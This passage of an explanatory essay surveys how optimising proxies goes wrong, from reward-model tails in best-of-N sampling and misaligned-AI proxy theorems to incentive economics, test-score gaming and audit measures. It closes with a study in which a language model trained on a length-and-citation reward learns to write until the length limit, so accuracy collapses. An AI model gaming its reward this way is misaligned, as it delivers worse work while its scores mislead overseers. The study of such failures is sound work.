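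For questions with right and wrong answers, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate when the damage begins. Suppose the scores of right answers are normal with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers are normal with mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, drawing more answers helps at first. Eventually the highest-scoring wrong answer overtakes the highest-scoring right one, at very roughly

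n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, n* is about 7. If the standard deviations are 1 and 1.25, it is about 3,000. So a fairly small change in how much wrong answers vary determines whether the problem appears after a few draws or thousands. As the number of draws increases beyond n*, the chance of choosing a right answer falls towards zero.

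El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the damage can be unlimited. They construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but has a heavier tail for worse options. The highest scores then come from terrible options, and the expected value of the goal falls to minus infinity. Checking that the measure is unbiased and equally precise for good and bad options would not reveal the problem.

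When the error depends on the goal, a heavier-tailed error can do less harm than a lighter-tailed one. Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse a goal that cannot go below 0 and averages 1, with large errors occurring mostly where the goal is low. Suppose the error N is always at least 1. If Pr(N > x) equals 1/x² for x ≥ 1, requiring a score above 100 reduces the expected goal to about 0.0001. If it equals 1/x³, a lighter tail, the expected goal falls to about 0.000001.

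### Leaving something out

A measure that omits something people care about can easily have errors that depend on the goal. Suppose people value x + y but measure only x. The error, which is the score minus the goal, is then −y, so any increase in x that reduces y makes the error larger.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the optimisation of a proxy without randomness. A state s consists of L attributes, and the true utility U(s) increases with each of them. A state is feasible if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also increases with each attribute, so raising any attribute brings the state closer to the limit. Each attribute i has a minimum value b_i. An optimiser maximises a proxy that increases with J < L of the attributes and does not depend on the others. U, C and the proxy are all continuous.

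Their first theorem is that if the optimiser settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its floor there. If one were still above its floor, the optimiser could reduce it slightly and spend the freed budget on an attribute that the proxy counts. That would raise the proxy, so the state could not be final.

This does not yet prove harm, because giving up something unimportant might still raise utility overall. The second theorem gives a condition for harm, which Neth, a philosopher who has examined the model, calls Compactness. It holds when, for every utility level u, the states with C(s) ≤ 0 and utility of at least u form a closed and bounded set, ignoring the floors. Loosely, moving far enough in any direction must either violate the constraint C(s) ≤ 0 or bring utility below u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that Compactness holds if and only if optimising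 every such proxy eventually lowers utility to any given level u or below, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough.

The model is illustrated with a content recommendation platform whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. If none of them can go below zero, the best result is 5 of each, for a total of 20. A platform that maximises only the sum of revenue and engagement quality ends up with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. In the paper's calculations, optimising any pair of attributes as the proxy eventually left the designers worse off than at the start.

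### Neth's critique

Neth (2026) argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that Compactness is the wrong condition. Suppose x is happiness and y is beauty, neither can go below 0, and true utility is x + y. The feasible states are those where 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. Utility is highest when x = y ≈ 3.32, where it is about 6.64. If someone maximises x alone, y falls to 0 and x rises to log₂ 19, so total utility is only about 4.25.

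Whether this is harmful depends on the starting point. From (3, 3), utility falls from 6 to 4.25, but from (2, 2) it rises from 4 to 4.25. Neither starting point uses the whole budget. If the optimiser uses up the slack first, before it reduces y, utility goes through these stages:

| Starting point | Utility at the start | After x uses up the slack | After maximising x |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 6 | 6.58 | 4.25 |
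| (2, 2) | 4 | 6 | 4.25 |

From (2, 2), x can rise to 4 without any loss of beauty. The optimiser then gives up both units of beauty to gain another quarter of a unit of happiness. So even where maximising the proxy is better than doing nothing, stopping early would be far better.

Compactness holds in this example for both starting points, so it cannot explain why one leads to a loss and the other to a gain. The floor on beauty limits the damage. If beauty could fall to −10, maximising x would give a utility of about −5.7, and both starting points would lead to a large loss. The theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell covers cases where the floors are low enough, and in practice they may not be.

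In another respect, Compactness is too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit. Neth replaces x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which always lies between 0 and 1. This function ranks all states as before, so moving from (3, 3) to the corner still lowers utility, but Compactness no longer holds.

Neth proposes two other conditions:

- *Minimal Balance*: in every affordable state where true utility is highest, at least one feature missing from the proxy is above its floor.
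- *Actual Balance*: at least one missing feature is above its floor now, and every affordable state in which that feature is at its floor is worse than the present one.

Together with the first theorem, Minimal Balance implies that maximising the proxy misses the best state, and Actual Balance implies that maximising it eventually leaves people worse off than at the start. In the example, Minimal Balance holds from both starting points. Actual Balance fails at (2, 2) but holds at (3, 3), because no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25. Neither condition requires utility to have meaningful units, and Actual Balance needs only a ranking of states.

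Actual Balance is a better condition, but it comes close to assuming the conclusion. The first theorem shows that the features missing from the measure end up at their floors, and Actual Balance amounts to the claim that people would then be worse off than they are now. Neth defends it by arguing that the world is already somewhat well-rounded and that there is some reason for the way things are. That is plausible for a school that already teaches music and history reasonably well and starts rewarding only arithmetic. It is less plausible for a place where most pupils cannot read or do arithmetic, because there may be little else to lose. The condition is still useful because it replaces an abstract question about closed and bounded sets with one that people can investigate, namely how bad things would be if everything the measure omits fell as low as it can go.

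*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) has a related result for cases where the possible states are bounded. A "tradeoff proxy" that leads to a utility of η or less exists if and only if some Pareto-optimal state has a utility that low. In Neth's example, the worst Pareto-optimal states are the two corners, worth 4.25 each, so no tradeoff proxy could do worse than x alone.

All these results about omitted features concern trade-offs, and the first theorem assumes that increasing any attribute always uses up some of the budget, which often isn't true in practice. An employer who rewards only output still has a reason to look after workers' health if sick workers produce less. Spending on health then partly pays for itself, and maximising output won't reduce health to its minimum. The theorem applies best to things that contribute nothing to the score, such as what happens to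 the workers after they retire.

The theorem also describes only where the optimiser ends up. Neth points out that we need further assumptions about the route to conclude anything about how long it takes to get there.

### Do real errors meet the assumptions?

There is little direct evidence about the tails of real errors, because measuring an error requires knowing the true value of the goal. Kwa and colleagues used Starling 7B-alpha, a reward model (an AI model trained on human judgements to score other models' outputs), to score 16,000 texts written by a language model. The scores looked approximately normal, but those for 30,000 strings of random tokens were harder to classify. They also searched for texts with extreme scores and found no sign of tails heavy enough to cause trouble. They treat light-tailed scores as a strong sign that the errors are light-tailed too, though they acknowledge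 that the goal and the error could both be heavy-tailed even when the score is not.

Independence is a more doubtful assumption. Earlier experiments found that optimising hard against small reward models makes the outputs worse, which should not happen if errors are light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues therefore suspect that the errors depend on quality in practice. If so, the theorems that guarantee continued improvement don't apply to the systems that motivated them. Harm may still be uncommon. When Gui and colleagues tested real reward models with best-of-N selection, top scores were rarely misleading, and only on coding tasks.

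Errors can also change when people start using a measure. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that feedback between an algorithm and its users produces heavy tails, and they built a small simulation of a recommender system to illustrate the danger. Their measure of user satisfaction was wrong only about how strongly past recommendations shape a user's tastes. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with true satisfaction. The version with the highest measured satisfaction had a true satisfaction of 986, while the best version reached 56,539. One invented example can't show how often this happens, as they acknowledge, but it shows that a measure can correlate highly with the goal and still give its highest score to a very bad option.

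Taking a larger sample doesn't fully solve the problem of defects among the highest scores. Gui and colleagues prove that a defect affecting only the top share δ of scores can change the average result of choosing the best of N by at most N × δ times the full range of the goal. A defect in the top 1 in 10,000 scores therefore changes the average result by at most 0.1 per cent of that range when choosing from ten options, but could dominate a choice from 10,000. In their simulations with Student's t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom, quality was still improving at N = 512, the largest number they tried, although they prove that it must eventually return to the average.

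## Why do people put effort into the score instead of the goal?

When people know that their scores matter, they act with the reward in mind, and their choices cause part of the measure's error. The theorems about tails treat that error as independent of anyone's choices. Economists have modelled the choices, and their models show how much effort goes into gaming and how much is lost as a result.

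### The Lucas critique

In the early 1970s, economists compared policies using large statistical models of the economy. They estimated from past data how households and firms responded to income, taxes and prices, then put a new policy into the same equations. In 1976, Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that such comparisons are invalid even if the equations forecast well. The equations summarise decisions that people based partly on what they expected policy to be. Under a different policy, people expect different things and decide differently, so the numbers in the equations change.

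One of his examples is the apparent trade-off between inflation and output. Sellers in his model see the price of their own product but not the general price level. When their price rises more than they expected, they can't tell whether demand for it has grown or all prices have gone up, so they produce somewhat more. Output therefore differs from its trend by k × (actual inflation − expected inflation), where k is a positive number. Suppose k is 0.5 and inflation has averaged 2 per cent for years, so everyone expects that rate. In years when inflation was 4 per cent, output was 1 per cent above trend, and an economist who saw this might advise the government to aim for 4 per cent permanently. But once sellers expect 4 per cent, output returns to its trend while inflation stays at 4 per cent.

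Lucas's argument is that the old relationship is an unreliable guide, so a policy may do better than forecast as well as worse. An investment tax credit, for example, lets a firm deduct part of the price of a new machine from its tax bill. Earlier researchers had estimated the effect of such credits as if firms thought each one permanent, but a firm that expects a credit to end soon will hurry to use it. Lucas calculated that a credit that is absent for five years on average and then lasts for one would affect firms' desired stock of machinery about 4.5 times as much as the permanent-credit assumption implied.

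The link between a test score and what pupils know is one such relationship, but working out how it changes once teachers' pay depends on the score requires a model of the teachers' choices.

### Several tasks, one measure

In the older economic theory of pay, a worker has one task, and the main argument against paying purely by results is that luck makes the worker's income risky. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers a worker with several tasks, so paying for results also affects how the worker divides attention between them. Its leading example was an American dispute over paying teachers by pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test.

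In the model, an employer cannot see how much effort the worker puts into each task, and pays a fixed sum plus α for each point of measured performance. Suppose the test measures basic skills, nothing measures thinking skills, and teachers would teach some of both without a bonus. As long as they continue to teach some of both, the best α is

α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on basic skills and on thinking skills, respectively. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂, which comes from the teacher's cost of effort, is the amount of effort on thinking skills that the teacher drops for each extra unit on basic skills. The denominator adjusts for luck in the scores. In it, σ² is the variance of that luck, r is the teacher's dislike of risk, and C₁₁ is how quickly extra effort on basic skills becomes more costly. Without luck, the denominator is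 1, and the best reward is the value of the extra effort on basic skills minus the value of the effort on thinking skills that it displaces.

Suppose B₁ is 10 and B₂ is 8. If each extra unit of effort on basic skills displaces half a unit on thinking skills, α should be 10 − 4 = 6. If it displaces 1.25 units, α should be zero, even though the test measures basic skills perfectly. If the two kinds of teaching help each other, so that each extra unit on basic skills adds half a unit on thinking skills, α should be 14. The right reward for a measured task therefore depends on tasks that nobody measures, and can't be worked out from the test's accuracy alone.

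Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a case where any bonus is a mistake. A building contractor will work eight hours a day for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how the hours are divided between careful work, which nobody can measure, and finishing on time. Say the job's value to the homeowner is the hours spent on care multiplied by the hours spent on speed. On a fixed wage, the contractor is willing to split the day evenly, for a value of 4 × 4 = 16. With any bonus for speed, however small, the contractor spends all eight hours on speed and the value is zero.

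This result is more extreme than what is likely to happen on a building site, because it assumes the contractor is exactly indifferent between the two kinds of work. A contractor who took some pride in careful work wouldn't abandon it for a bonus of a few pence. The formula for teachers is a better general guide, and under it the best choice is usually a weaker bonus rather than none.

Some business practices fit the theory. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that fast-food chains such as McDonald's owned about 30 per cent of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees kept at least 90 per cent of sales after royalties, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically got no explicit bonus for sales or profit. On their account, a franchisee who owns the business also cares about its long-term value, so strong rewards for current sales do less harm. They also cite research on electronics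 firms, where how hard it was to measure individual sales best predicted whether a firm employed its own salespeople instead of using independent agents. Such comparisons show that firms behave roughly as the model predicts, but not that they do so for the reasons Holmstrom and Milgrom give.

The theory suggests remedies other than a weaker bonus. An employer can give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, so that a strong reward for the first kind does not draw effort away from the second. An employer can also hire managers for what they already care about. *Misaligned agents* (2026) argues that even the best contract leaves managers putting too many resources into what is well measured, and that paying more for the badly measured activity would only increase gaming. *The value of non value maximizing managers* (2026) proposes appointing someone who already favours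 the badly measured activity, such as a company's social impact. Strong rewards for profit then offset that person's own preference. This depends on the employer recognising such a person at the interview, when candidates have a reason to pretend.

### Baker's angle between value and measure

In 1992, the economist George Baker studied a related problem in which an employee does one job but knows things about each day's circumstances that the employer does not. The employee works hardest on the days when effort raises the measure most, which may not be the days when it helps the firm most. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that this is mathematically the same as having several tasks, with effort in each set of circumstances counting as a separate task.

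Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, later described performance measures by their distortion and risk. Risk is how much luck affects the score. Distortion is the mismatch between what raises the score and what raises value, and Baker expressed it as an angle.

Suppose a teacher can put effort into explaining (a₁), giving feedback on homework (a₂) and drilling test tricks (a₃). The three quantities in the model are:

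- the value of the teaching, V = 3a₁ + 4a₂ + 0a₃
- the measure, P = 3a₁ + 4a₂ + 5a₃
- the teacher's cost of effort, C = ½(a₁² + a₂² + a₃²)

The surplus is V − C, the value of the teaching minus what the effort costs the teacher. Fixed pay only divides this surplus between the school and the teacher, so it does not affect the calculation.

If the school could choose the efforts directly, it would increase each one until the next unit cost as much as it was worth. That gives a₁ = 3, a₂ = 4 and a₃ = 0. The value is 9 + 16 = 25, the cost is ½(9 + 16) = 12.5, and the attainable surplus is 12.5.

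But the school can only pay a bonus of s per point. The teacher then maximises sP − C by increasing each effort until its marginal cost equals the bonus it brings in, so the efforts are a₁ = 3s, a₂ = 4s and a₃ = 5s. The value is 9s + 16s = 25s, and the cost is ½(9 + 16 + 25)s² = 25s². The surplus is 25s − 25s², which is greatest at s = ½. At that bonus, the efforts are 1.5, 2 and 2.5, the value is 12.5 and the cost is 6.25. The surplus is 6.25, half of what was attainable.

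| Bonus per point | Score | Value of the teaching | Cost of effort | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 12.5 | 6.25 | 1.56 | 4.69 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 12.5 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| 0.75 | 37.5 | 18.75 | 14.06 | 4.69 |
| 1 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| 1.25 | 62.5 | 31.25 | 39.06 | −7.81 |

Teaching improves with each row of the table, unlike the nails in Wentworth's factory. A bonus above 0.5 does harm because the burden of the extra effort, much of it spent on drilling, outweighs the benefit of the extra teaching. If each unit of effort spent on drilling also damaged pupils' education by 5, the damage would exactly cancel the benefit of the better teaching, and the best bonus would be zero.

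The 50 per cent is also the squared cosine of the angle between the two sets of weights, drawn as arrows d = (3, 4, 0) for value and y = (3, 4, 5) for the measure. The teacher's efforts always lie along y, and the bonus determines only how far along. Multiplying the matching weights and adding the products gives d·y = 9 + 16 + 0 = 25. The arrows have lengths √25 = 5 and √50 ≈ 7.07, so the cosine of the angle between them is 25/(5 × 7.07) ≈ 0.707. The angle is therefore 45 degrees, and the squared cosine is 0.5.

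That is no coincidence. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, shows that with this cost function the best linear bonus always yields a share of the attainable surplus equal to the squared cosine, provided the worker doesn't mind risk. If the worker does mind, the share is

(d·y)² / ((d·d)(y·y)) × 1 / (1 + rσ²/(y·y)).

The first factor is the squared cosine and the second accounts for the loss from luck. If rσ² is 50 in the teacher's case, the second factor is also one half, and the school gets 25 per cent of the attainable surplus. Removing all the luck from the test would raise this to 50 per cent, and any further improvement would need a smaller angle.

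Budde also shows that how well a bonus works depends on the effort people end up making, not on the weights alone. Suppose drilling costs the teacher four times as much, perhaps because an inspector might walk in. The cost becomes ½(a₁² + a₂² + 4a₃²), and the teacher drills a quarter as much for a given bonus. The best bonus rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and yields 80 per cent of the attainable surplus, although the test has not changed. If drilling instead costs a quarter of the original amount, the best bonus yields 20 per cent.

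### Why past correlation does not reveal the angle

People often choose performance measures by how well they correlate with value. Sloof and van Praag (2014), in *Testing for Distortions in Performance Measures*, describe Baker's objection that a correlation calculated before the measure is rewarded misses any distortion that appears afterwards. In their example, client satisfaction may be informative about a salesperson's work until it affects the salesperson's pay. The salesperson can then easily raise it by selling at low prices or giving products away.

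In the three-task example, the error can be large. In a year without a bonus, nobody drills test tricks, so score and value correlate perfectly whatever weight the measure gives to drilling. But the best bonus would yield 100 per cent of the attainable surplus if that weight were 0, 20 per cent if it were 10, and about 6 per cent if it were 20.

A low correlation can be equally misleading. If the measure's weights match the value weights but luck moves the scores a lot, the angle between the two sets of weights is still zero, and a worker who doesn't mind risk will do exactly what the employer wants.

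Introducing the bonus may not reveal the problem either. If all teachers respond in the same way to a bonus of 0.5, each teacher's score rises by 25 and the value of each teacher's work rises by 12.5. Half of the improvement in scores comes from gaming, but the ranking of teachers is as accurate as before. The correlation between scores and value falls only if some teachers game more than others.

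### When some people are better at gaming

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, model that situation. Each person has a natural action, what they would do if nobody were judging them, and a gaming ability, which determines how easily they can push the action higher. In *Improving Information*, their later work on the same framework, gaming ability covers skill at manipulation, how much a person gains from a better result, and willingness to cheat. An observer wants to know the natural action but sees only one number, which depends on both. Frankel and Kartik find that as the stakes rise, or gaming becomes easier, the number becomes more informative about gaming ability and less informative about the natural action.

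A small example shows why. Pupils' natural scores and their gaming ability g each have a variance of 1, and the two are unrelated. Adding x points to a score takes x²/(2g) of effort. Colleges want to know the natural score, so they count each extra point on the test as only b points of natural score. If the pupil gains w for each point in the colleges' estimate, an extra point on the test is worth w × b, and the pupil adds wbg points. The variance of the scores is then 1 + w²b². The colleges' best choice of b is the share of this variance that comes from natural scores, so b = 1/(1 + w²b²). Solving this for different stakes w gives the following shares.

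| Stakes (w) | Variance due to natural scores | Variance due to gaming ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 20% | 80% |
| 30 | 10% | 90% |

The colleges limit the damage by marking scores down, because pupils then gain less from gaming. If the colleges took scores at face value when the stakes were 2, pupils would game twice as much and natural scores would account for only 20 per cent of the variance. The loss would also be smaller if the pupils with the highest natural scores were the best at gaming, since high scores would still go to those pupils.

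Frankel and Kartik point out that sharing scores with more users can make them less informative to the original ones. Suppose the colleges' decisions create stakes of 2, and employers then start looking at the same scores, which raises the total to 10. The share of the variance that reflects what colleges want to know falls from 50 to 20 per cent, although neither the colleges nor the test has changed. They apply the model to credit scoring and web searching as well as school testing. Credit scores might become less informative to lenders in the same way if landlords and employers began to rely on them.

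Gaming therefore does harm in two separate ways. In Baker's model, it wastes effort even if everyone games equally and the ranking stays accurate. In Frankel and Kartik's model, it also makes the ranking less accurate.

### What the designer has to know

In all these models, the person who designs the policy or reward lacks some information but knows a great deal else.

| Model | What the designer knows | What stays hidden or unpredictable |
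|---|---|---|
| Lucas | How decisions depend on the policy rule, which the public also understands | Responses to unannounced or improvised changes |
| Holmstrom and Milgrom | What each task is worth, what effort costs the worker, and how much luck affects the measure | How much effort goes into each task |
| Baker | The same, including how much each task raises the measure | Effort, and any measure of value precise enough to write into a contract |
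| Frankel and Kartik | The stakes, and how natural actions and gaming ability vary across people | Any one person's natural action and gaming ability |

A school that introduces a new bonus rarely knows this much, and the most serious gap in its knowledge is likely to be a way of gaming the measure that nobody there has thought of. Suppose the school in the three-task example doesn't realise that drilling raises scores. It believes the measure exactly matches the value of the teaching, so it sets the bonus at 1 per point and expects a score of 25 and a surplus of 12.5. But the teacher also drills, and the score is 50. The school gets the teaching it expected, worth 25, but pays twice the bonus it had planned, and the surplus is zero.

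## How can one tell that a measure has lost its link?

The school that set its bonus at 1 per point expected a score of 25 and got 50. If its teachers had put twice the expected effort into explaining and giving feedback, and none into drilling, the score would also have been 50, and the teaching would have been worth 50 instead of 25. Better teaching and drilling both raise the score, so the school can't tell from the score which it has paid for. It needs other evidence of what pupils know.

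Watching how people behave is of limited help. In Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues (2011), *The Performance of Performance Standards*, the economists Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke discuss job-training agencies that raised their employment figures by preferring applicants who were already close to finding work. This was a mistake only if those applicants gained less from training than others would have, which is hard to show without knowing how each group would have fared otherwise.

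Detailed records sometimes contain traces that honest work is unlikely to leave. Courty and Marschke describe how Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt looked for cheating teachers by combining unexpected jumps in a class's scores with suspicious patterns in its pupils' answers. A gifted teacher might produce the jump, but the two together are harder to explain without cheating. Paul Oyer compared firms whose accounting years end on different dates and found that sales varied more at the end of those years, when salespeople's bonuses are worked out. These methods can be convincing, but they find only the kinds of gaming that someone thought to look for.

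### Comparing the link before and after the reward

In *A General Test for Distortions in Performance Measures*, Courty and Marschke (2008) proposed comparing how closely the measure and the goal are associated before and after the measure starts to affect rewards. This test can be used without knowing how people game the measure.

Sloof and van Praag (2008), in *The Degradation of Distorted Performance Measures*, set out the model behind the test. Leaving out some terms, it has two equations:

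- the measure, p = (ν + η)e + wg + luck
- the value of the work, V = νe − ζg + luck

Here e is productive effort and g is gaming. A unit of productive effort adds ν to value, V, and ν + η to the measure, p, so the measure may overstate or understate its contribution. A unit of gaming adds w to the measure and takes ζ from value. Effort costs the worker e²/2 and gaming costs g²/2, so a worker paid β per point chooses e = β(ν + η) and g = βw. In the full model, people also respond to an older measure and make some effort that raises everything, so p and V can be correlated even before p is rewarded.

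All these quantities differ between workplaces or years, so when β rises, gaming and misdirected effort make the measure vary in ways that value does not. Courty and Marschke show that if the correlation between p and V falls after the reward begins, the measure is distorted. If the covariance of p and V also falls, and incentives as a whole have not weakened, at least part of the distortion is gaming. In an earlier version, *A General Test of Gaming* (2004), they treated any fall in the correlation as a sign of gaming.

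For example, suppose real performance has a variance of 1 across schools, and independent luck adds another 1 to the variance of scores. A bonus then leads schools to game their scores to different degrees, which adds a third unit of variance.

| Situation | Correlation of score and real performance | Covariance |
|---|---|---|
| No gaming | 0.71 | 1 |
| Gaming that does no harm | 0.58 | 1 |
| Gaming in which each point gained costs half a point of real performance | 0.26 | 0.5 |

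The test misses gaming that is equal everywhere, as in the three-task example. And if the bonus also raises the variance of real performance from 1 to 4, harmless gaming would leave the correlation at 0.82, higher than before the bonus. So a fall in the correlation is evidence of distortion, but one cannot take the lack of a fall as evidence that the measure is sound.

Courty and Marschke applied the test to a US federal job-training programme when it began to judge agencies by how trainees were doing three months after they left. The agencies did not choose the new measures, so they cannot have adopted them because of the measures' earlier success. Courty and Marschke report evidence consistent with distortion, but Sloof and van Praag describe the support as weak. The study's main contribution is probably its method.

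### Executives and Economic Value Added

Sloof and van Praag then applied the test to private companies. In the 1990s, many firms began paying their top executives according to Economic Value Added (EVA), a measure that the consultancy Stern Stewart had trademarked. In its basic form, EVA is operating profit after tax minus a charge for the capital the firm uses. If a firm has an after-tax operating profit of $120 million and uses $1 billion of capital, charged at 10 per cent, its EVA is $20 million.

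The researchers found 67 firms on the New York Stock Exchange that had adopted economic value added (EVA) as a measure for executive pay, on average in 1995. They treated each firm's shareholder return relative to other companies as the goal, and calculated how closely yearly changes in EVA followed it over the eight or ten years before and after adoption. For comparison, they paired adopters with firms of similar size in the same industry that did not use such a measure. After they dropped firms with too few years of data, 34 pairs remained.

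The average correlation over the eight-year windows fell from 0.295 to 0.070 among adopters and rose from 0.012 to 0.104 among the comparison firms. The difference between the two changes, −0.317, is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006).

But the adopters' correlation was unusually high to begin with, and firms that saw a high correlation were more likely to adopt the measure. Some of those high correlations would have been luck, and would have faded anyway. This is regressional failure again, with firms selecting a measure instead of an applicant. Sloof and van Praag therefore made a second set of 31 pairs, in which both firms had started with nearly the same correlation:

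| Pairs matched on | Years on each side | Change among adopters | Change among comparison firms | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry and size | 8 | −0.225 | +0.092 | −0.317 | 0.006 |
| Industry and size | 10 | −0.193 | +0.049 | −0.241 | 0.025 |
| Starting correlation | 8 | −0.226 | −0.062 | −0.164 | 0.029 |
| Starting correlation | 10 | −0.211 | −0.119 | −0.093 | 0.135 |

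With the better-matched pairs, the estimate falls by about half or more, and over ten years it is no longer statistically significant. There is still reasonable evidence that the link weakened, but a simple before-and-after comparison would have overstated how much.

I would put less weight on the evidence of gaming.

The covariance test points to gaming. Over eight years, the covariance among adopters in the first set of pairs fell by 4.0 relative to the comparison firms (p = 0.016). But among adopters alone it fell only from 1.7 to 0.9, a change that could easily be chance, while among the comparison firms it rose from 1.0 to 4.3. Most of the difference therefore comes from firms that never used EVA, and it is evidence of gaming only if the adopters' covariance would have risen similarly without EVA.

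Sloof and van Praag suggest that one way to game EVA is to turn down investments that pay off late. A project that costs $100 million and earns nothing in its first year lowers that year's EVA by $10 million, however profitable it later becomes. They cite earlier research in which firms that adopted EVA sold more assets and cut new investment, though it was unclear whether this reduced their value. They also warn that EVA may still be less distorted than the alternatives. The test can show that a measure has got worse, but choosing between two measures requires testing both.

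### Audit measures

An audit measure is a second, unrewarded measure of the same goal. If a school's rewarded test scores rise because pupils know more mathematics, their scores on another mathematics test should rise too.

Koretz (2015), in *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability*, explains that most studies of inflated scores work this way. In the United States, the audit measure is often the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a low-stakes national test. Like the 20-word spelling test, any test samples only part of its subject, so real gains on one test should also appear on another test of the same subject.

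Teachers can inflate scores by moving time towards the material on the test, which Koretz calls reallocation. Suppose a syllabus has five equally important topics and the test covers two. If pupils improve by 20 points on those two and fall by 10 points on the other three, the test shows a gain of 20, but the average gain across the syllabus is only 2. An audit test covering all five topics would show the difference. The original test's scores are accurate for the two topics it covers, but those topics don't represent all five.

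Coaching can make even the score on a single topic misleading. Koretz's example is a preparation book that told pupils to memorise common whole-number solutions to Pythagoras's theorem, such as 3, 4 and 5. Pupils can then answer questions that use those numbers even if they don't understand the theorem. An audit test with the same numbers would not detect this, so it has to cover the same subject while avoiding the incidental features that teachers have learned to expect.

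A gap between scores on two tests doesn't always mean inflation, because the tests may match the curriculum to different degrees. Koretz argues that inflation is likely when the gap is large and the tests are meant to support very similar conclusions. Pupils may also try less hard on a test that doesn't count, so a difference in trends is more informative than a difference in levels.

A *self-monitoring assessment*, which Koretz and Anton Béguin proposed in 2010, builds the audit into the rewarded test. Most questions follow the usual pattern, while some test the same material in ways that coaching is unlikely to have covered. Suppose pupils' success rate rises from 60 to 75 per cent on the usual questions but only from 50 to 53 per cent on the audit questions. The gap has grown from 10 to 22 points, which a constant difference in difficulty would not explain. Pupils sit both kinds of question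 on the same day, so differences in effort are less of a problem than with a separate test. The audit questions need regular replacement because teachers will study them too.

Neal (2013), in *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System To Pursue Two Objectives*, argues instead for separate tests, because officials want both to know whether this year's pupils have learned more than last year's and to reward good teaching. Comparing the two years requires some questions of known difficulty, so many tests repeat 20 per cent or more of the previous year's questions. The repeated questions are supposed to resemble the whole test, which makes last year's test very useful for coaching.

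Suppose 10 of a test's 50 questions are repeats, and pupils would normally get half of the repeats and half of the new questions right. If they memorise the answers to the repeats, their score rises directly from 25 to 30. The test maker also uses the repeats to judge how able this year's pupils are, so it would conclude that they had improved enormously and that the 40 new questions must be unusually hard. It could then raise the scores further.

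Neal would keep a conventional low-stakes test to track what pupils know, and reward teachers based on a different test with no repeated questions and few predictable formats. The second test could not show whether pupils had improved since last year, but it could rank pupils well enough to compare teachers. The conventional test would also serve as an audit measure, as long as officials did not attach rewards to it.

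### Following the link over time

Researchers can sometimes use old records to check whether a measure has become less informative, even if nobody planned a test in advance. The h-index, which universities use in hiring and promotion, is the largest number h for which a scientist has h papers with at least h citations each. *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation* (Koltun and Hafner, 2021) analysed millions of papers and hundreds of millions of citations across four fields, and found that the correlation between scientists' h-indices and the scientific awards they received had fallen substantially.

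They connect the decline with changes in authorship. A paper with 100 authors can raise 100 h-indices, and dividing the credit among them reduced the decline. This shows that the measure has become less useful, but not that rewarding it was the cause. Research teams may have grown because experiments became larger, and there is no comparison group of scientists whose careers did not depend on the h-index.

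*The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015) tests a more specific prediction using American subprime mortgages issued between 1997 and 2006, when lenders increasingly sold their loans to investors (known as securitisation). Investors saw reported facts such as the borrower's credit score, but not everything a lender could learn by talking to the borrower. A lender that planned to sell the loan had less reason to care about the unreported facts.

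Suppose half of the applicants with a given credit score have secure jobs and a 5 per cent risk of default, while the other half have insecure jobs and a 25 per cent risk. A lender that keeps its loans rejects the second group, so the records show a default rate of 5 per cent for that score. Once the lender can sell the loans, it accepts both groups and the rate rises to 15 per cent. The credit scores are as accurate as before, but a model fitted to the old records now predicts only a third as many defaults as occur.

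Rajan and colleagues found that as securitisation grew, the interest rate on a loan became a worse predictor of default. A model fitted to the earlier period also predicted too few defaults later, particularly among borrowers for whom the unreported facts mattered most. A general economic decline could have caused more defaults than expected, but it would not so easily explain why the model's error was larger for those borrowers. This makes their case for a change in lenders' behaviour stronger than a falling correlation alone would.

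### A rolling correlation during AI training

Developers of AI systems can follow the link much more closely, because training produces thousands of scored outputs within hours. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a fairly small language model, on yes-or-no legal questions. The reward depended only on an answer's length and the number of citations and legal terms it contained. They also recorded a true reward, which they did not use in training, of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. They then calculated the correlation between the two rewards over a moving window.

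Over about 15,000 outputs, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero. On 320 separate questions, accuracy fell from 50 to 7.2 per cent, mainly because the share of responses with a properly stated answer fell from 90 to 10.9 per cent. The model had learned to write until it reached the length limit. The instructions asked for the answer at the end, so the limit probably cut off many answers.

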